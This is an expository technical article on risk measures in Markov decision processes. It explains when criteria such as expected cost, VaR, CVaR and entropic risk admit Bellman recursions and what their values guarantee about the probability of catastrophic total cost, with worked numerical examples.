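# Risk measures with Bellman recursions and what they guarantee about catastrophic total cost

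## Total cost, its tail, and the Bellman recursion

Risk-sensitive planning is the study of how to choose a series of actions when the spread of possible outcomes matters as well as their average. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent picks actions, incurs costs, and moves to random next states whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The theory goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Its classical aim is to optimise an expected total or a long-run average (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*). The expected total can be optimised efficiently with the Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the end of the problem and computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

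A policy can have a low expected total cost and still carry a small chance of disaster. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority. One remedy is to replace the expectation with a risk measure, which maps the probability distribution of the cost to a single number and can give more weight to high costs. However, the Bellman recursion relies on a property of expectations that most risk measures lack. Some risk measures do have a recursion, but it is not obvious what their values imply about the chance of a disaster.

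### The model and a small example

In an MDP with a finite horizon, an agent in state s takes an action a, incurs a cost g(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The run ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on the whole history of the run. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

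The total cost C is the sum of all the costs incurred in one run, and a higher total is worse. Because the moves are random, C is random, and its distribution depends on the policy. If a total of c or more counts as a catastrophe, the catastrophe probability is P(C ≥ c).

In a small example, the run ends at once with cost 0 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the agent reaches a state where it chooses between a sure cost of 5 and a gamble that costs 0 or 8 with equal probability, so there are two policies to compare.

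| Policy | Distribution of C | Mean | P(C ≥ 5) | P(C ≥ 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | 0 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0 with probability 3/4, 8 with probability 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gamble has the lower mean cost. At a threshold of 8 the sure cost is safer because it never reaches 8, but at a threshold of 5 the gamble is safer. Which option is safer therefore depends on the threshold c.

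### Why expected cost obeys a recursion

Let Vₜ(s) be the expected cost still to come when the agent is in state s at step t and follows a given policy, with action a in that state. The cost at step t is certain once s and a are fixed, so it comes out of the expectation. What remains is the expected cost from step t + 1 onwards. Expectations have the tower property: the average of a quantity equals the average of its conditional averages. The agent can therefore average first over everything that happens after the next state, and only then over the next state itself. By the Markov assumption, the inner average depends on the next state s′ alone, so it is Vₜ₊₁(s′). This gives

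Vₜ(s) = g(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and the value after the last step is zero.

To find the best policy, put a minimum over actions in front of the right-hand side:

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { g(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

This is valid because the weights P(s′ | s, a) are never negative, so lowering the expected cost from any next state never raises the expected cost from s. A continuation that is best from s′ is therefore best however the agent got there, and an optimal policy can ignore the past.

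With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, but the recursion finds an optimal one with about 4,000 multiplications. In the example, the choice state has value min(5, 4) = 4, because the gamble costs 4 on average, and the start state has value ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. Gambling therefore minimizes expected cost.

### Two questions to ask of a criterion

Two easily confused questions arise when judging a criterion for a planner: whether a recursion over the problem's original states can optimise it, and whether the criterion's value bounds P(C ≥ c).

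Expected cost satisfies a Bellman recursion but gives a poor bound on the tail of total cost. When costs are nonnegative, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C]/c. For the gamble and c = 8, the bound is 2/8 = 0.25, which equals the true probability. For the sure cost, it is 2.5/8, about 0.31, although the true probability is zero. A planner who chose the policy with the lower bound would pick the gamble, the only one of the two that can reach 8.

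The catastrophe probability is the opposite case, since it trivially bounds itself but has no Bellman recursion on the state alone. Suppose the agent in the example reaches the choice state with an accumulated cost of 3. The sure cost of 5 brings the total to 8, a certain catastrophe, while the gamble ends at 3 or 11 and fails half the time. An agent who arrives with no accumulated cost should instead take the sure cost. The best action depends on the accumulated cost, so no value attached to the state alone can give the right answer. Expected cost avoids this problem because the 3 adds equally to both options. Exponential utility also avoids it, because exp(β(3 + X)) = exp(3β) · exp(βX) and the common factor does not change the ranking.

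Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures*, describe the general obstacle to a Bellman recursion for static risk measures, which are computed from the distribution of the total cost C alone. A large class of these measures applies a nonlinear function to C before averaging, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into a part for the current cost and a part for later costs.

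The computing time this takes depends on the size of the numbers. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies MDPs with whole-number costs and asks whether some policy keeps the total within a budget with at least a given probability. Minimising the expected total takes polynomial time, but the budget question is EXP-complete for MDPs in general, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. When a run can never return to an earlier state, the question is PSPACE-complete, so it is very probably still intractable. It remains hard even in a Markov chain, where there are no choices and the only task is to compute the probability.

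These results assume that the input lists costs in binary. A budget of a million takes only 20 binary digits, but a table with one row for every amount already spent needs up to a million rows per state. If the budget is a small whole number, the table is small and the problem is easy. Haase and Kiefer also give an everyday example in which choosing the option with the lowest mean is a mistake. Someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average.

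### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The two most common tail measures come from finance. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the cost exceeded in at most a fraction α of runs or, more exactly, the smallest z with P(C > z) ≤ α. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that it also solves a minimisation problem:

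CVaR = min over θ of { θ + (1/α) E[max(C − θ, 0)] },

where VaR is a value of θ that attains the minimum. They assumed for simplicity that the cost has no jumps in its distribution. The formula also works with jumps, when the edge of the worst fraction may fall inside a group of runs with equal cost.

At α = 0.5, the sure cost has a CVaR of 5. The gamble's worst half consists of the quarter of all runs that cost 8 and another quarter that cost 0, so its CVaR is 4. At α = 0.1, every run in the gamble's tail costs 8, so its CVaR is 8, while the sure cost's CVaR is still 5.

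Both measures bound the catastrophe probability. If the VaR at level α is below c, then P(C ≥ c) ≤ α by definition. CVaR is never less than VaR, so a CVaR below c implies the same bound. The gamble has a CVaR of about 6.7 at α = 0.3, so P(C ≥ 8) is at most 0.3; the actual probability is 0.25. At α = 0.1 its CVaR is 8, which is not below the threshold, so this argument gives no bound.

VaR does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are. If the cost of 8 in the gamble were 800 instead, the VaR at α = 0.3 would stay at 0, while the CVaR would rise to about 667. This is one reason to prefer CVaR when the size of a disaster matters as well as its frequency.

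Notation varies between authors. Here α is the size of the tail, so a smaller α is more cautious, and c is a threshold on total cost. The parameter β > 0 appears in the entropic risk (1/β) log E[exp(βC)], which for small β is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A larger β means more aversion to risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev use β for the confidence level 1 − α, while Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use it for a discount factor. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) maximise rewards in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, so their CVaR of a reward is minus the CVaR of the corresponding cost.

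### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Applied to costs, monotonicity means that a cost that is no higher than another in every outcome must not count as riskier. Under translation invariance, adding a fixed cost of 3 must raise the risk by exactly 3, and under positive homogeneity, doubling every cost must double the risk. Subadditivity means that the risk of two costs taken together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

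The mean plus the variance, a natural first choice of risk measure, violates monotonicity. A fair gamble between costs of 0 and 8 has mean 4 and variance 16, so it scores 20. A sure cost of 8 scores only 8, although it is never lower than the gamble's cost.

VaR is not subadditive. At α = 0.3, two independent runs of the gamble policy each have a VaR of 0, because each has only a 0.25 chance of any cost. Together they cost something with probability 7/16, about 0.44, and more than 8 with probability 1/16, so their joint VaR is 8. CVaR is subadditive. Here it is about 6.7 for each run and 9.7 for the pair, which is less than the sum of the two. Entropic risk, like VaR, is not coherent. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) notes that it is convex but not positively homogeneous.

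Coherence does not determine whether a risk measure has a Bellman recursion. CVaR is coherent but has no recursion over the original states, while entropic risk has one even though it is not coherent.

### Law invariance and time consistency

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the total cost, not on when or in what order that cost is revealed. VaR and CVaR are the standard examples. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, point out that two losses can have the same distribution even if one becomes known early and the other stays uncertain until the last moment. For example, the gamble policy costs 8 with probability 1/4, after two coin tosses. A single draw at the first step could instead decide whether the agent pays 8, with the same probability. CVaR at α = 0.5 is 4 in both cases.

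Time consistency is the idea that an agent should have no reason to later change a policy it chose at the start. Shapiro and Pichler (2016) trace this idea to Bellman in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*. They call it "a rather vague principle" because it does not specify the criterion the agent applies at later stages.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, state this precisely. If two plans cost the same now, and the first is no riskier than the second at the next step whatever has happened by then, the first must be no riskier than the second now.

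VaR at α = 0.3 violates this in the running example. At the next step, the sure cost has risk 0 if the run has ended and 5 in the choice state. The gamble has risk 0 and 8 in the same two cases, because a cost of 8 now has probability 1/2, which is above α. So the sure cost is no riskier than the gamble in either case. From the start, however, the sure cost has a VaR of 5 and the gamble a VaR of 0. An agent that minimises VaR with α held at 0.3 therefore plans to gamble but chooses the sure cost when it reaches the choice state. CVaR at α = 0.5 produces the same reversal. Hau and colleagues note the related consequence that under VaR or CVaR there may be no stationary optimal policy, or no deterministic one.

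Time consistency is the tower property in another form. Write Rₜ(C) for the risk of the total as assessed at step t, with everything up to then known. Beiglböck and colleagues show that, for measures satisfying monotonicity and translation invariance and giving zero risk to a zero cost, time consistency is equivalent to

Rₜ(C) = Rₜ(Rₜ₊₁(C)).

If the equation holds, a lower risk at step t + 1 implies a lower risk at step t by monotonicity. For the converse, Rₜ₊₁(C) is itself a cost whose value is known at step t + 1, so its risk at that step is Rₜ₊₁(C), the same as the risk of C. By assumption, two costs with equal risk at step t + 1 have equal risk at step t, which gives the equation. The equation fails for the gamble under VaR at α = 0.3. At the start, the left side is 0, but the right side is 8 because the later risks are 0 or 8 with equal probability.

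A nested risk measure satisfies the equation by construction, because it applies a one-step measure at every step, from the last back to the first. Ruszczyński and Zhang report that every time-consistent measure satisfying their basic conditions has this form. Such a measure is usually not law invariant. With one-step CVaR at α = 0.5, the gamble policy has a nested value of 8, because the worst half of outcomes in the choice state costs 8 and the worst half at the start is arriving in that state. The single early draw has a nested value of 4, although its total cost has the same distribution.

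Rigter gives a similar example without choices, a two-step chain with four equally likely end states, the two worst of which cost 4 and 2. The CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.5 is 3, but the nested value is 4 because the nested calculation counts only the worse half of the transitions at each step.

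## Exponential utility: Howard and Matheson's model

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson modeled an agent with constant risk aversion. They ranked policies by their certain equivalent, the sure amount that the agent considers equal to the random total. Constant risk aversion means that adding 3 to every possible total adds exactly 3 to the certain equivalent. An exponential utility function has this property, and for costs it makes the certain equivalent the entropic risk (ERM), (1/β) log E[exp(βC)].

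Howard and Matheson solved runs of fixed length with a backward recursion. For endless runs they developed a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a stationary policy and improving it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace the name "risk-sensitive MDP" to Howard and Matheson's paper, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean entropic risk in particular.

### A recursion that multiplies

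Let Wₜ(s) be the expected value of exp(βX), where X is the cost still to come from state s at step t. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, a cost g paid now contributes the factor exp(βg), which comes out of the expectation because it is certain once the agent has chosen an action. The tower property then gives the recursion:

Wₜ(s) = min over a of { exp(βg(s, a)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Wₜ₊₁(s′) }.

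After the last step no cost remains, so W = exp(0) = 1. The minimum is valid because the weights exp(βg)P are never negative, just as the probabilities P are never negative in the recursion for expected cost.

Taking logarithms, with Vₜ = (1/β) log Wₜ, gives the recursion in units of cost:

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { g(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)) }.

The recursion is the same as for expected cost, except that the entropic risk of the next value replaces its average. For the problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, expected cost takes 4,000 multiplications, and the multiplicative form takes about 400 more, one for each combination of state, action and step. The logarithmic form is safer on a computer because the multiplicative form can produce numbers too large for standard double-precision arithmetic, such as exp(750) for a total cost of 1,500 at β = 0.5.

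Because the logarithm is increasing, a policy minimises ERM exactly when it minimises expected exponential cost. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) adds that a single policy is optimal for every subproblem, so the agent has no reason to switch policies partway through. The recursion remains a standard tool. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) starts from the same formula, written for rewards, and extends the approach to teams of agents that each see only part of the situation.

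In the running example, the sure cost of 5 has value exp(5β) at the choice state, and the gamble on 0 or 8 has value ½ + ½ exp(8β). The value at the start state is the average of the chosen option's value and 1, the value of ending at once.

| β | W at the choice state, sure cost | W at the choice state, gamble | ERM from the start, sure cost | ERM from the start, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.61 | 2.81 | 2.67 |
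| 0.5 | 12.18 | 27.80 | 3.77 | 5.33 |

The agent gambles when β is below about 0.13, as it does under expected cost, and takes the sure cost when β is higher. As β grows without limit, the ERM of each policy approaches that policy's worst possible total cost, which is 5 for the sure cost and 8 for the gamble.

The recursion does not help the planner choose β. If a total of 8 is a catastrophe, a planner with β = 0.1 picks the only policy that can cause it, and under that policy it happens with probability 1/4. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) lists as a practical weakness that β is hard to interpret and does not correspond to a tail level α. β also depends on the units, so a planner who switches from dollars to cents must divide it by 100 to keep the same preferences.

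### Long-run growth as an eigenvalue

When a process never ends and keeps producing costs, the total is infinite under every policy. Howard and Matheson therefore compared stationary policies by their certain equivalent per step, which is the ERM of the first n costs, divided by n, in the limit of large n.

For a fixed stationary policy, each backward step multiplies the vector of values by the same matrix, with entries

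M(s, s′) = exp(βg(s)) P(s′ | s).

The matrix M is the transition matrix with each row weighted by the exponential of that state's cost. After many multiplications by M, the vector grows by a constant factor λ per step, where λ is M's largest eigenvalue. The expected exponential cost therefore grows at the rate log λ, and the certain equivalent is (log λ)/β per step.

Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, give a short proof for chains in which every state can reach every other and there is no fixed cycle. The Perron–Frobenius theorem on nonnegative matrices then ensures that λ is a single positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector h has only positive entries. The two satisfy

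λh(s) = exp(βg(s)) Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′).

This equation determines h only up to a constant factor, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful. Each ratio measures how much worse it is to start in one state than in another.

A machine costs nothing while it works and 1 per step while it is broken. It breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a slow repair succeeds with probability 0.5 per step. With β = 1 the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5e, 0.5e), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.564. The certain equivalent is therefore log 1.564, or 0.447 per step, well above the average cost of 1/6, or about 0.167 per step. The entry of h for the broken state is 6.64 times that for the working state, so starting with a broken machine is worse than starting with a working one by the equivalent of a one-off cost of log 6.64, about 1.89.

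Suppose the owner can also buy a fast repair, which costs 2 and always succeeds. Policy iteration scores each action with the current h. The slow repair scores e(0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 6.64), about 10.4, and the fast repair scores exp(2) · 1, about 7.4, so the owner switches. Solving the eigenvector equation again shows that the switch lowers the certain equivalent to 0.351 per step, but it raises the average cost from 0.167 to 0.182. A slow repair also costs 2 on average, but it can take many steps, and exponential utility gives heavy weight to the runs in which it does.

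Solving for λ and h exactly in every round is slow in a large problem. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023) proved in *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration* that a few applications of the recursion can replace the exact solution. Because the recursion is multiplicative, the values could grow without bound, so the algorithm rescales them in each round. In their simulations, the algorithm took less computation than value iteration or policy iteration.

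These methods need conditions on how the states connect. Howard and Matheson assumed that under every stationary policy, each state can reach every other and the states do not follow a fixed cycle. *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost* (Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández, 2005) gives an example where this assumption fails. An agent incurs a cost of 1 per step in a state that it leaves with a fixed probability, and no cost after leaving.

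If the probability of staying is 0.9, the ordinary average cost is zero from both states because the agent eventually leaves the paying state. However, the agent is still there after n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ, and by then exp(βC) has reached exp(βn). The product of the two, (0.9 exp(β))ⁿ, grows with n when β exceeds −log 0.9, about 0.105. At β = 0.5 the certain equivalent is 0.79 per step from the paying state and 0 from the free one, so the growth rate depends on the starting state even though the process always ends in the free state. At β = −log 0.9 the rate is zero from both states, but the optimality equation has no solution.

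Murthy and colleagues propose fixing problems of this kind by adding a small probability ε of jumping to any state. The best policy for the altered problem loses an amount of order ε in the original one.

### When the value becomes infinite

The same example raises a harder problem when the objective is the total cost. Suppose the agent pays 1, then continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. The mean total is 10, and the chance of a total of 100 or more is about 3 in 100,000. The expected exponential cost is a geometric series with the ratio 0.9 exp(β). It converges only if that ratio is below 1:

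E[exp(βC)] = 0.1 exp(β) / (1 − 0.9 exp(β)).

| β | ERM of the total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 10 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 30.3 |
| 0.105 | 54.6 |
| 0.1054 and above | infinite |

Each extra unit of cost is 0.9 times as likely as the last, but exponential utility multiplies its weight by exp(β). Once β reaches 0.1054, the weight grows at least as fast as the probability falls, so the ERM is infinite. Limiting the number of steps keeps the ERM finite, but its value then mostly reflects the limit that the planner chose. With at most 1,000 steps and β = 0.5, the ERM is about 790, although the mean is still 10.

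Su and colleagues, who use this one-state example in their proof, worked out when the total is safe to optimise. They assume that the MDP is transient, meaning that under every stationary policy the expected number of visits to each state before the end is finite. Equivalently, under every such policy, the matrix of transitions among the non-terminal states has a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) below 1.

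Transience guarantees a finite expected total cost but not a finite ERM. For the ERM, let B be the matrix with entries B(s, s′) = exp(βg(s)) P(s′ | s) over the non-terminal states, and let b(s) be exp(βg(s)) times the probability that the run ends on the next move from s. Runs that make k moves between non-terminal states before ending contribute Bᵏb to the expected exponential cost, which is therefore the sum of Bᵏb over all k ≥ 0.

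Su and colleagues show that this sum is finite only if B also has a spectral radius r below 1. The Perron–Frobenius theorem gives a nonnegative row vector f with fB = rf, so fBᵏb = rᵏ · fb. Transience means that the run eventually ends from every state, so fb is positive. If r is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and the sum diverges. In the one-state example, B is the single number 0.9 exp(β).

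In their main theorem, Su and colleagues prove that if the optimal value is finite, some stationary deterministic policy attains it, and no policy that uses the whole history does better. The optimal W is also the unique solution of the Bellman equation. Earlier results required all costs to have the same sign, so that stopping was either better than every state or worse than every state. Su and colleagues allow costs of both signs. The usual contraction argument fails here, and successive values can move up and down, so they bound the value between an upper and a lower sequence and show that both have the same limit.

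Three standard algorithms then carry over with small changes. Value iteration starts from W = 0, so that for a fixed policy the k-th value counts only the runs that end within k steps, and the values rise towards the answer. Policy iteration works if it starts from a policy with a finite value, but Su and colleagues have no practical way to find one. The linear programme avoids that difficulty:

maximise Σ W(s) subject to W(s) ≤ exp(βg(s, a)) [P(end | s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)] for every s and a.

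The linear program has one variable for each state and one constraint for each pair of state and action. The coefficients exp(βg) are usually irrational, so a computer must round them, and Su and colleagues leave open how much the rounding matters.

Without transience, the Bellman equation can have many solutions. Suppose that in some state the agent can either wait there at no cost or stop at a cost of 1. The equation for that state is W = min(W, exp(β)), and every number from 0 to exp(β) solves it. Waiting forever has value 1, and stopping has value exp(β).

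Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, analysed such cases in general. He calls a policy contractive if its version of B has all its eigenvalues strictly inside the unit circle. If every other policy has an infinite cost from some state, the equation has a unique solution and the usual algorithms find it. Otherwise the true optimum may not solve the equation, and value or policy iteration may not find it. The best value among contractive policies is then the largest solution.

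### What discounting does

Many planners avoid infinite totals by discounting. They multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, and minimise the discounted total. With costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted total never exceeds 10, so its ERM is finite for every β.

For expected cost, discounting is equivalent to stopping at a random time. With a cost of 1 per step, discounting at γ = 0.9 gives an expected total of 10, and so does charging the full cost but stopping with probability 0.1 after each step. Su and colleagues show that this equivalence fails for ERM. In the one-state example, the discounted total is exactly 10 in every run, so its ERM is 10 for every β. With random stopping, the ERM is 30.3 at β = 0.1 and becomes infinite at a slightly larger β. Discounting removes the risk of a long run from the model, so it is a poor substitute for random stopping when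 the danger is that the process may go on too long.

Discounting also changes the agent's attitude to risk over time. Write ERM(X; β) for the entropic risk of X at parameter β. If the agent pays g now and γX later, then

ERM(g + γX; β) = g + (1/β) log E[exp(βγX)] = g + γ ERM(X; βγ).

The last step multiplies and divides by γ. One step ahead, the agent therefore plans with the parameter βγ, and t steps ahead with βγᵗ. The Bellman equation needs a separate value for each of these parameters:

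V(s; β) = min over a of { g(s, a) + γ ERM(V(s′; βγ); βγ) },

where the entropic risk is over the random next state s′.

Suppose the choice between a sure cost of 5 and the gamble on 0 or 8 can come up at any step, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The effective parameter is 0.141 at step 12 and 0.127 at step 13. Since the preference switches near 0.13, the agent takes the sure cost through step 12 and gambles from step 13 onwards, even though the state and the options are the same. The best policy therefore depends on the state and the step number, but it needs no record of past costs.

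In *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976), Jaquette showed that optimal policies exist for this criterion but need not be stationary. Chung and Sobel derived optimality equations for discounted problems in 1987. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues turn these equations into algorithms with a guaranteed error bound. Their policies vary with time only in the first N steps and are stationary afterwards, and N grows with the logarithm of 1/error. By their formula for value iteration, with β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a maximum cost of 1, reaching an error of 0.01 in the expected exponential cost takes 107 iterations, and reaching 0.0001 takes 151.

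A common shortcut keeps β fixed at every step. This gives recursive entropic risk:

R(s) = min over a of { g(s, a) + γ ERM(R(s′); β) }.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) reports that this criterion always has a stationary deterministic optimal policy, whereas optimizing the ERM of the whole discounted total can lead to policies that are not time-consistent. The inconsistency arises if the agent resets its parameter to β at each step instead of letting it shrink as planned. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data a learner needs under the same criterion.

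Recursive entropic risk differs from the ERM of the discounted total, but it is never smaller. The proof uses the facts that ERM is monotone and that it never decreases as β increases. To show the second, take b < β and let Y = exp(bX). Because β/b is greater than 1, Jensen's inequality gives E[Y^(β/b)] ≥ (E[Y])^(β/b). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives ERM(X; β) ≥ ERM(X; b).

Now fix a policy. Let Tₙ(s; b) be the true ERM, at parameter b, of the discounted cost over n remaining steps, and let Rₙ(s) be the recursive value at β. The claim is that Tₙ(s; b) ≤ Rₙ(s) for every b up to β. With no steps left, both are zero. If the claim holds for n, then

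Tₙ₊₁(s; b) = g + γ ERM(Tₙ(s′; bγ); bγ) ≤ g + γ ERM(Rₙ(s′); bγ) ≤ g + γ ERM(Rₙ(s′); β) = Rₙ₊₁(s).

Since bγ ≤ β, the claim for n applies with bγ in place of b, and monotonicity then gives the first inequality. The second also follows from bγ ≤ β. Setting b = β gives the result for n steps, and letting n go to infinity extends it to infinite runs with bounded costs.

The recursive value can be much higher than the true ERM when the risk is distant. Consider a cost of 0 or 8 with equal probability, ten steps from now, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Its expected discounted cost is 1.39, its true ERM is 1.85 and its recursive value is 2.32. In the repeated choice between the sure cost and the gamble, an agent using the recursive criterion takes the sure cost at every step. A low recursive value guarantees that the ERM of the discounted total is low, but the policy with the lowest recursive value may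 not have the lowest ERM.

Neither number gives much protection against a late disaster. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1,000 at step 50 adds only about 5 to the discounted total. A bound on the probability that the discounted total reaches c therefore does little to limit P(C ≥ c), where C is the undiscounted total cost.

### How hard the exact computation is

*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an agent can reach a given ERM, which is the entropic-risk counterpart of Haase and Kiefer's budget question. In these games, one player maximises the ERM of a total reward and an opponent minimises it. An MDP is the special case with no opponent. All rewards are zero or positive, which corresponds to costs that are zero or negative.

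Baier and colleagues' method requires non-negative rewards, so that for a reward r the factor exp(−βr) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. They build a new game in which, after each reward r, play continues with probability exp(−βr) and otherwise falls into a trap. The expected value of exp(−β × total reward) then equals the probability of reaching, without falling into the trap, a region where no more reward is available. Minimising the probability of reaching a set of states is a classical problem that can be solved by choosing a fixed action for each state. Optimal strategies for entropic risk therefore need no memory or randomisation. For positive costs, the factor exp(βg) exceeds 1 and cannot be a probability. Baier and colleagues leave mixed signs as an open problem.

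The sign also matters for infinite totals. In one of their examples, a risky action earns a total of either 2 or infinity with equal probability, and a safe action earns 6. With base 2 in place of e and β = 1, the risky action's entropic value is −log₂(½ · 2⁻²) = 3, so the agent prefers the safe action. The 1/2 probability of an infinite reward raises the value only from 2 to 3, whereas any positive probability of an infinite cost makes the ERM of a cost infinite.

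The remaining difficulty is arithmetic. Even a total reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, at base 2 and β = 1, has the ERM log₂(4/3), which is irrational. An algorithm that must decide whether an ERM reaches a threshold exactly has to compare such numbers without error. Baier and colleagues obtain different answers for different inputs:

| Input | Deciding whether an MDP's optimal ERM reaches a threshold |
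|---|---|
| Base e, general numbers | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Rational base and rational numbers throughout | In PSPACE |
| Rational base, whole-number rewards, and small rewards, β and threshold | Polynomial time |

Schanuel's conjecture is an unproved statement in number theory about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. If it is true, an algorithm can settle every comparison of this kind.

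An approximate value is enough for most planning, and Baier and colleagues compute the optimal ERM of an MDP to within an error ε in time polynomial in the size of the model, log(1/ε), β times the largest reward, and 1/(β times the smallest non-zero reward). The method rounds each factor exp(−βr) closely enough to control the relative error, then solves an ordinary linear programme. It is fast unless the products of β and the non-zero rewards are very large or very small.

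## Why only exponential utility has an exact recursion

Entropic risk obeys an exact recursion because an exponential turns a sum into a product. Several theorems show that, apart from the mean and the worst case, almost no other criterion does. The theorems rest on different assumptions, which matter to a planner because dropping any one of them allows other criteria to have exact recursions.

### How CVaR reverses a plan

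In the running example, half of all runs end immediately at no cost, and the rest reach a choice between a sure cost of 5 and a gamble on 0 or 8. Suppose the planner minimises CVaR at α = 0.5 with a backward recursion, which evaluates the choice state first. There, the CVaR is 5 for the sure cost and 8 for the gamble, so the recursion chooses the sure cost.

Measured from the start, however, the sure cost has a CVaR of 5 and the gamble a CVaR of 4. The gamble is therefore the better plan, but the recursion has already discarded it.

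A different way of scoring the choice state would not help. Suppose that ending at once costs 6 instead of 0. Measured from the start, the sure cost then has a CVaR of 6, and the gamble has a CVaR of 7, the average over a quarter of runs that cost 8 and a quarter that cost 6. The sure cost is now the better choice, although nothing has changed in the choice state or after it. Any rule that picks the action only from what can happen from the choice state onward therefore gets one of the two versions wrong.

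The ranking cannot reverse in this way under exponential utility. At β = 0.5, the expected exponential cost in the choice state is 12.18 for the sure cost and 27.80 for the gamble. The value at the start is half of that number plus half of a term for ending at once, which is 1 if ending costs 0 and exp(3), about 20.1, if it costs 6. This term is the same for both options, so the value at the start is 7.81 lower for the sure cost in either version.

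### Independence and translation

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which criteria a recursion can optimise in undiscounted problems with a finite horizon. Their procedure works backwards and stores the whole distribution of the remaining cost from each state, where an ordinary recursion stores one number. In each state it keeps the action whose distribution has the best score under the criterion. They call a criterion Bellman optimisable if this procedure finds an optimal policy in every MDP. If the procedure fails for a criterion, no recursion that stores less can be exact for it either.

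Write s(ν) for the score of a cost distribution ν, where lower is better. Marthe and colleagues prove that a Bellman optimisable criterion must have two properties:

- Independence: if s(ν₁) ≤ s(ν₂), then mixing both with the same third distribution ν₃, in the same proportions, keeps the order.
- Translation: if s(ν₁) ≤ s(ν₂), then adding the same fixed cost to both keeps the order.

The proof uses a small MDP for each property. For independence, the agent moves with probability λ to a state where it chooses between ν₁ and ν₂, and otherwise to a state that leads to ν₃. If mixing with ν₃ reverses the order of ν₁ and ν₂, the procedure keeps the wrong option. The running example is this MDP with λ = 1/2 and a sure cost of 0 as ν₃. For translation, the agent incurs a fixed cost before it chooses between ν₁ and ν₂.

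| Criterion | Independence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, entropic risk | holds | holds |
| Worst possible cost | holds | holds |
| VaR, CVaR | fails | holds |
| P(C ≥ c) | holds | fails |
| E[C²] | holds | fails |

Quantiles fail independence because the correct tail level in a state depends on what happens in runs that don't reach it. If α = 0.3 and runs that end at once cost 0, the worst 30% of all runs are the worst 60% of those that reach the choice state, so the agent should use level 0.6 there.

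If ending at once costs 20 and α is 0.6, the runs that end at once make up 50 of the 60 percentage points in the worst-case tail. The remaining 10 points are 20% of the runs that reach the choice state, so the right level there is 0.2. An agent that keeps using 0.6 gives the gamble a VaR of 0, against 5 for the sure cost. It therefore gambles, even though the VaR from the start is 8 with the gamble and 5 with the sure cost. This reversal is the opposite of the one at α = 0.3, so simply making the agent more or less cautious would not fix both.

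The catastrophe probability does not satisfy the translation property, because at a threshold of 8, an earlier cost of 3 is enough to make the gamble safer than the sure cost.

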